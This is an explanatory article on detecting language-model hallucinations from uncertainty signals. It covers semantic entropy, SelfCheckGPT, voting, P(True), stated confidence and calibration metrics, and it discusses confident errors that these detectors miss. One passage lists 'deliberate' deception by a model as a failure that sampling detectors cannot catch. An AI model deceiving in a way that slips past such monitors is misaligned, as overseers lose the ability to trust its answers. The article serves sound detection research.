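# Uncertainty-based hallucination detection and the confident errors it misses

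## What uncertainty-based detection measures and what it assumes

Uncertainty-based hallucination detection methods look for a language model's mistakes by measuring how uncertain the model is. A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. The methods need no reference answer or search engine, so they can run on questions that nobody has checked. They are limited because a model's uncertainty tends to rise with its error rate but doesn't always do so.

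A model's wrong answers can vary from one attempt to the next or stay the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show a model answering "Is 3691 a prime number?" three times. It answered no every time, twice giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19, although 3691 is prime.

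Repeating the birthday question shows that the model's answers are unreliable, because it gives three different dates and at most one can be right. A reader can see this without knowing anything about Kalai. But when the model repeats its false answer about 3691, a reader who takes repetition for reliability will trust that answer more.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call a mistake like the birthday a confabulation, meaning an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They designed their detector for confabulations and state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. The answer about 3691 is a consistent error, a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every sample. The wider term *confident error* covers any wrong answer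 that scores as certain on the confidence measure in use. Newer models still make confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, reports substantial numbers of high-confidence wrong answers under every scoring method used, although the share depended on the method.

### From a distribution over answers to a score

A language model does not store one answer per question. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along the way gives a probability for any complete answer:

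p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Sampling draws an answer from this distribution. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the distribution by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. For example, if three one-token answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

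A detector measures some property of the model or its output and converts it into a single score that estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. It computes this score without the correct answer, which researchers use only to train some detectors and to evaluate all of them. The detector can measure the probability of the answer's tokens, a statement of confidence in the model's output, or activity inside the network. It can also measure agreement among several sampled answers, as with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

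Sampling settings affect which errors count as consistent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, draw 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and label an error consistent if all 15 match the greedy answer in meaning. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.95 and the right one with probability 0.05, all 15 samples will be wrong about 46% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to about 96%, though the underlying model is the same. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, saw this effect in practice when lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 caused more of the model's wrong answers to register as certain.

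### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers grade confidence scores on two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

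ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, specifically whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if the right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.4, the right answer has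 higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

A score can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Imagine two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right. An overconfident model attaches 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. With ten equal bins, all its answers land in the top one, where average confidence is 97.8% and accuracy is 70%, so it is very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.28. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a cutoff at 97% would reject every wrong answer and keep every right one. A flat model attaches 70% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this flat case to show that calibration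 is a property of a whole set of answers.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines both properties, so it doesn't show which one is at fault. Lower is better, and the flat model scores 0.21 against the overconfident model's 0.27. To separate the two properties, statisticians split the score into parts. One part, resolution, measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. The overconfident model has the highest resolution possible here, and the flat model has none.

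Real confidence signals show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement between answers and a reading of internal states. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are statistically indistinguishable, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, so they are not strictly comparable. Training can also improve calibration alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy.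 From an easier to a harder mathematics benchmark, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

For detection, poor calibration is therefore a less serious fault than failing to rank answers. AUROC does not change under any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes for changes of temperature. Anyone with a set of graded answers can rescale the overconfident model's scores without changing its AUROC. Rescaling cannot help the flat model, because its scores do not rank the answers to begin with.

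Detection papers mostly report AUROC for a related reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values, so neither can be read directly as a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where people and software act on the number itself. They are right about a user who reads "90% sure" on a screen, but a detector that only has to decide which answers to hold back first needs to rank them correctly, which is what AUROC measures.

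A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss consistent errors. Suppose four-fifths of a model's mistakes score below every right answer, while the remaining fifth get exactly the same score as the right answers. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Most people would call that excellent, even though the detector cannot distinguish one mistake in five from a right answer. Simhi and colleagues object to AUROC because a good overall ranking can coexist with wrong answers of high certainty.

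### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty in the model

A model's answer distribution can be spread out even when the model knows the facts. The question "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has several correct answers, including Spain (women's football), South Africa (men's rugby) and Australia (men's cricket). A model that knows all three may split its answers evenly among them, and spread alone can't distinguish that split from a guess among three possible birthdays.

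Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of training data would let a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence. More data or a relevant document reduces epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters in practice because a model that doesn't know a birthday should look it up, while a model given the World Cup question should ask the user which sport they meant.

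Most detectors do not make the distinction. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), this leads to false alarms, because an ambiguous question raises the uncertainty score and the detector then predicts an error that may not be there. The paper proposes estimating ambiguity separately and correcting the score for it. The meaning of "aleatoric" also varies. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use it for any variation among one model's own answers, so the three birthdays would count as aleatoric even though the cause is ignorance.

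### The shared assumption

False alarms mean losing some useful answers, but missed errors are more serious. They arise because all these detectors assume, in some form, that errors come with doubt, meaning probability spread over rival answers or some measurable trace of it. Sampling methods assume, as Zhang and colleagues explain, that a model's sampled answers should be similar if it has the relevant knowledge and should diverge and contradict one another if it doesn't. Detectors based on token probabilities assume that wrong answers are less probable than right ones, as Tan and colleagues note. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, relies on the weaker assumption that the activations differ in some way between right and wrong answers, whether or not the difference amounts to doubt.

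Sampling methods assume that a model's errors come from ignorance and that ignorance spreads probability across many answers. Both assumptions hold in the birthday example, where a model with no information about the date has 365 candidates and little reason to favour one.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives when agreement guarantees a correct answer. Agreement is high and wrong only if one wrong answer holds most of the probability. If the wrong probability always spreads evenly over at least L alternatives, no wrong answer can hold more than 1/L, so any answer with agreement above 1/L must be correct. With three alternatives, the threshold is one third. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong alternative, so the threshold is 1 and agreement guarantees nothing, which is part of why 3691 is such a bad case. Among questions where the models' most common answer was wrong,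 the median estimate of L was only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. That puts the threshold at roughly 67% to 75% agreement for a typical error, and higher for the half of errors that were more concentrated than the median.

The assumption can fail when the model has doubts but the score distorts them. In the audit of six labs, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol placed almost all its answers in the 90–100 confidence range, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers out more. It is hard to infer a model's uncertainty from a score that is almost always near 100. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant, is one known cause of such distortion.

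The assumption can also fail when a model shows no uncertainty about a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, ran a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers at a time. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 746 first-round votes were unanimous, and 100 of those were wrong. All 746 have the same agreement score, so no threshold on that score can separate the 100 wrong votes from the correct ones.

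A model can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues collected questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly, then asked them again after a preamble in which a child asks for help with a school project. When asked directly which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, an instruction-tuned Llama model correctly answered hydrogen chloride. After the preamble, it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero. The preamble was chosen because it brings out such errors, so the example shows that they occur but not how common they are in ordinary use. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) treat knowledge and certainty as separate axes and find errors in all four combinations, including wrong answers given with certainty by a model that lacks the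 relevant fact.

Many real errors fall between those where the model's uncertainty is distorted and those where it is absent. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Wrong answers averaged 0.115 and right ones 0.060, which shows some uncertainty, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was 0.58. Probes on the same models' internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92. An error that is nearly undetectable from a model's answers may therefore still be detectable from its internal states. If the internal states also look as they do for a correct answer, changing the score won't help, and detecting the error requires evidence from a differently worded question or from outside the model.

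## Sampling several answers: self-consistency, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

The most direct way to detect a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. Most versions need only the text of the answers, so they work on commercial models that don't expose their probabilities or internal states. The technique began as a way to get more questions right, and the work that introduced it showed that it also yields a confidence score.

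### From voting to a confidence score

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The usual practice was greedy decoding, which produces a single chain.

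In one example from the self-consistency paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled chains, it reached the correct answer, 25, once by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 and once by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, majority voting over sampled answers raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

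Voting helps if correct chains converge on one answer while mistaken chains scatter. In that case the size of the majority is informative as well. Wang and colleagues compared the share of samples behind the winning answer with accuracy on GSM8K, found a strong correlation, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. The resulting score is very simple:

agreement = samples giving the most common answer ÷ all samples

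The useful information came from comparing the answers with one another, and the probabilities of the individual chains added almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the chain's length-adjusted probability, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain count, because PaLM gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities.

Counting votes requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. Wang and colleagues noted that voting could extend to free text with a good way to tell whether two answers agree. Two such methods, SelfCheckGPT for passages and semantic entropy for short answers, appeared in early 2023.

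### SelfCheckGPT: comparing a passage with its resamples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the usual assumption of sampling methods to whole passages. It assumes that when a model writes a passage again, the facts it learned should recur and the details it invented should change.

The detector takes the passage under test, draws 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, and checks every sentence of the original against each of the 20. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction across the N samples:

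score(sentence) = (1/N) × Σ P(sample n contradicts the sentence)

Another version prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the replies, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If 14 of the 20 replies are "no", the sentence scores 0.7. The version that needs the least computation counts words and treats a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other samples.

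To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score 73.0 out of 100, matching the share of sentences with errors. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5 at best, compared with 92.5 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version and 93.4 for its prompting version.

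Those figures are less impressive than they look because the baseline is so high. In a harder test, the detectors had to find the entirely false sentences in passages that were not wholly fabricated. Guessing scored 29.7, the best use of token probabilities 38.9, the NLI version 45.2 and the prompting version 53.2. Resampling clearly helps here, but it still fails to separate many errors from correct sentences.

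The prompting version takes a lot of computation. The average passage has eight sentences, so checking each one against 20 samples takes about 160 comparisons. Cutting the samples from 20 to four lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 78.3 to 76.5. When Manakul and colleagues compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the model's samples, the correlation rose to 85.9.

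### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy takes into account how many different answers a model might give, whereas SelfCheckGPT only scores contradictions. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024.

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads more evenly over more outcomes. It is hard to apply to text because many different strings mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, although the answers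 agree far more in meaning. Merging the two forms of "Paris" gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

The full calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability of each. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at a temperature of 1.
2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. The check includes the question, because the single word "Paris" makes no claim by itself.
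3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, then divide by the total so that the clusters sum to one. This gives P(C), the estimated probability of meaning C.
4. Compute the entropy over the clusters:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

Two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other. One-way entailment isn't enough, because a precise answer entails a vaguer one. "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse, so the two go into separate clusters.

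Multiplying more token probabilities makes an answer's total probability smaller regardless of its content, so Farquhar and colleagues adjust for length by using the average log-probability per token. They say this has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. For those, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which replaces the third step with a count, so that P(C) is the share of samples in cluster C. Suppose that ten answers fall into three meanings, split 6/3/1:

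SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning score −(1 × ln 1) = 0, whether they are all right or all wrong, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer.

Entropy also depends on how the minority answers split, which agreement ignores. A 6/4 split and a 6/1/1/1/1 split both have an agreement of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. A model whose answers split between two candidates therefore scores as less uncertain than one whose four minority answers all differ.

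In this form, the score applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. Farquhar and colleagues grade a separate answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, and use the ten samples only to estimate how reliable the model is on that question.

### Longer text

A paragraph makes many claims, and simply regenerating its sentences doesn't work well because the order of topics can vary. One version of a biography might turn to the person's family where another turns to their career. The entropy would then be high even if the model gave the same facts every time.

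Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning claims back into questions. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model then answers each question three times. The detector computes the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contain phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", it assigns maximum uncertainty.

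This procedure takes 18 new answers per claim. Farquhar and colleagues report that most of its errors come from the step that generates the questions, some of which miss obvious aspects of the claim.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that come with some of these datasets because the models made too few mistakes with the passages included.

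Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, and its scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Naive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, scored 0.691. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, scored 0.698. A simple probe scored 0.687.

For the biography test, GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy detected the false claims better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the detectors had discarded the most suspect fifth of the claims. With only 45 errors from one model, the test shows that the method can work on paragraphs but provides little evidence of how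 large its advantage is.

These evaluations scored each method on all wrong answers, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe the results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. It also outperformed the probe, which could in principle detect any kind of mistake. They take this as a sign that confabulations are a principal category of error.

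### What the method cannot catch

In a blog post accompanying the paper, Farquhar and colleagues list three cases that semantic entropy will miss:

- Training has given the model wrong facts or a faulty style of reasoning.
- The model's training does not carry over to a new setting.
- The model is engaged in what they call "deliberate" deception.

They add that a user can be moderately confident of ruling out a careless error but should not rely on the method for more than that, because other failures come from different mechanisms, which can leave the model's answers perfectly stable.

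The more consistently a model repeats an error, the more likely the error is to escape detection by sampling. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q on each independent sample, the chance that all k samples give that answer is q^k.

| Probability of the wrong answer (q) | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
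| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q, ten samples almost never all give that answer at q = 0.5. All ten do so 60% of the time at q = 0.95 and 90% of the time at q = 0.99, and the entropy is then zero. A detector would need 59 samples at q = 0.95 and 299 at q = 0.99 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one different answer.

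Even then, the different answer would prove little. A model that gives a *right* answer with probability 0.95 produces the same pattern of nine or ten matching samples. Taking more samples only makes the estimate of q more precise. Sampling can separate right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that a model repeats its right answers more reliably than its wrong ones.

### Better estimates from fewer samples

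McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) also show, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, that discrete semantic entropy is too low on average when estimated from a small sample, because the sample misses some of the meanings the model would eventually produce. Under a simple distribution in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

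Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. A standard approach is to look at the species seen only once. If there are many, there are probably others not yet seen. For answers, this gives an estimate of coverage, C:

C = 1 − (meanings seen exactly once ÷ number of samples)

The corrected entropy multiplies each cluster's share, p, by C, then divides each term by the chance that n samples would have included that meaning at all:

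SE = −Σ [C p ln(C p)] ÷ [1 − (1 − C p)^n]

In the 6/3/1 example, one meaning appears once, so C is 0.9 and the entropy estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues refine this correction by combining it with another estimate of the number of meanings. On a biomedical question set, their version cut the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate by more than half for all five models tested. They also found that the estimated number of meanings alone was among the best ways to flag wrong answers. *SENECA* (2026) presents another estimator designed for small samples.

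With ten identical answers, however, no meaning appears exactly once, so estimated coverage is 1 and the standard correction leaves the score at zero. The correction improves the estimate only for questions where the samples already show some disagreement, so it doesn't help detect an error that every sample repeats.

Using fewer samples also saves computation. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, though they consider about five samples enough. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but each new answer needs checking against only one member of each existing cluster, so ten identical answers take nine comparisons. The entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues use for these comparisons is also much smaller than the language models that write the answers, so each comparison takes less computation.

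Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples needed by using a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. They start with a prior belief about how probability might divide among meanings, based partly on a small training set, and update it after each sample. Token probabilities constrain the estimate further. If the string "Paris" has probability 0.7, the meaning "Paris" must have at least 0.7, however few samples there are. The method can keep sampling until its uncertainty about the entropy is low enough, so it draws more samples for hard questions than for easy ones.

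On average, it matched the error detection of the original method with 59% of the samples. Its advantage was largest with the fewest samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.737, against 0.670 for discrete semantic entropy, and five gave 0.763 against 0.734. A single sample was often enough for a competitive estimate. If one short answer has a token probability of 0.97, the entropy must be low and there is little reason to sample again. This is efficient when the answer is right, but it also means that short, confident errors get the least checking.

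### Clustering mistakes

Semantic entropy is reliable only if the answers are clustered correctly. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment check was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a conversation. Its mistakes include both grouping answers that differ in meaning and separating answers that mean the same thing.

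Semantic entropy gives a false alarm when it puts answers with the same meaning in separate clusters. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are correct, but Farquhar and colleagues report that the method put them in separate clusters and predicted a confabulation. Wrongly separating one of ten equivalent answers from the other nine raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33, the same as one real disagreement.

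Treating answers with different meanings as the same can hide an error. For example, encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, but in one case the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that anyone using the method in production first check real examples from their own application.

Some newer methods replace the entailment check. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their distance in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. This method needs no entailment model but still requires a cutoff for how close two answers must be to count as one.

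### How the method ranks in 2026

Semantic entropy remains a standard point of comparison, but several 2026 benchmarks rank it much lower than the *Nature* paper did. The broadest of them is *OpenHalDet*, by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), which runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Every detector scores the same generated answers, and the sampling methods share the same five extra samples per question. These are the average AUROCs on question answering for five of the detectors:

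| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

Semantic entropy ranks last of these five on every model. Perplexity ranks first, though it needs no extra samples and only measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model. Length-normalized entropy also does better than semantic entropy, even though it does not group answers by meaning. This result reverses the central comparison of the 2024 paper.

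The smaller number of samples is unlikely to be the main reason. Ciosek and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B with five samples, and discrete semantic entropy scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on their four datasets. The results differ most in mathematics, where Ciosek and colleagues report 0.86 on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, while Li and colleagues report 0.52 for the same model, averaged over SVAMP and GSM8K.

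Differences in the type of answer probably explain much of this. *OpenHalDet* has models write out their reasoning on mathematics problems. If the detector clusters the whole text, two solutions that reach the same number through different reasoning may not entail each other, and nearly every sample could form its own cluster. The question-answering average in *OpenHalDet* also includes multiple-choice tests, where an answer may be a single letter. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for answers that state one thing in a sentence, and it seems to be much less useful for other types of answer.

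Other comparisons show similar results, but their evidence is weaker. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.825 for its own detector, which combines 31 features. Its authors had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two small models compressed to run on phones and laptops. Semantic entropy ranked last on one model, scoring 0.691, and first on the other, scoring 0.892. These scores are very imprecise because the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, and the 95% interval for 0.691 runs from 0.50 to 0.86. The more useful result is that a simple word-overlap score was statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy on both models.

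*OpenHalDet* also weakens the argument that, since semantic entropy beat a simple probe, confabulations must dominate. A stronger probe, trained on labelled answers from the same datasets, outscored semantic entropy on question answering by 0.10 to 0.22 on all four models. Poor clustering and the advantage of training on similar questions may each explain part of that gap. But a substantial share of errors could still be ones that show up in a model's internal states and not in disagreement between its answers.

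## Stated confidence, self-evaluation and probes of internal states

A detector can also score an answer without comparing it with other samples. It can ask the model to judge the answer, ask for a confidence level in words or numbers, or read the activity inside the network. These methods usually need only one answer, so they take much less computation than sampling ten. They could also, in principle, flag an error that the model repeats in every sample.

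### P(True): asking the model to mark its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced P(True). The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the model's reply as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to (A) divided by the total it assigns to (A) and (B). If (A) has a probability of 0.72 and (B) has 0.18, the score is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80.

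Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Each answer is then a single token, its letter, so probability doesn't split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". P(True) turns an open question into one with two lettered options.

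On trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them than when judging their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it considers valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them.

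One remedy was to show the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. For example, a model asked whether James Monroe was the third president would also see Thomas Jefferson, John Adams and George Washington in a list of "brainstormed ideas". This clearly improved the scores on short answers and helped less on code and word problems. However, it reintroduces the weakness of sampling, because the model sees no alternative when all five samples give the same wrong answer.

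P(True) can catch a repeated error if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model that calls 3691 divisible by 7 could discover its mistake by multiplying 7 by 527, which gives 3689. But P(True) uses the probability of the next token, so the model can't work through the multiplication first. If the error is a false claim that the model has learned, there may be nothing to work out, and the model is likely to judge the claim true again when it checks.

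### Verbalized confidence: asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level, which the detector reads from the text. This works on any chat model, including those that don't expose token probabilities. The stated level also applies to the claim rather than its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word is a likely continuation.

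Stated confidence did well in early tests. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of these models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, which is the agreement score from the previous section. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement.

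Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On science exam questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four. Tian and colleagues also measured ranking, using the area under a curve that plots accuracy as the model answers more questions in order of decreasing confidence. On the science questions, this area fell from 0.843 to 0.815, so the stated probabilities were closer to the model's accuracy but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, ECE was still 0.198 with four guesses.

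Xiong and colleagues found that on grade-school word problems, most of the confidences models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and that accuracy at each level was much lower than the stated confidence. They suggest that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence.

Clustering hurts ranking as well as calibration, because right and wrong answers often get the same number. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% for nine-tenths of its right answers and seven-tenths of its wrong ones, and 80% for the rest. About two-thirds of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are then tied, and the AUROC is only 0.60.

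Xiong and colleagues tried several prompts to make the numbers more informative:

- The model reasons step by step before stating its confidence.
- A separate chat session receives the question and the answer and judges how likely the answer is to be correct.
- The model states a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the detector multiplies them. Ten steps at 95% give about 60%.
- The model gives several guesses with a probability for each, as in the work by Tian and colleagues.

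Suitable prompts greatly reduced calibration error, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult, especially on questions that needed professional knowledge. Methods that used token probabilities did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one example. Xiong and colleagues call the gap narrow, and neither figure is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Sampling several answers improved the ranking. One of the combined scores weights each sample by its stated confidence:

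confidence = stated confidence of the samples that match the answer, added up ÷ stated confidence of all samples, added up

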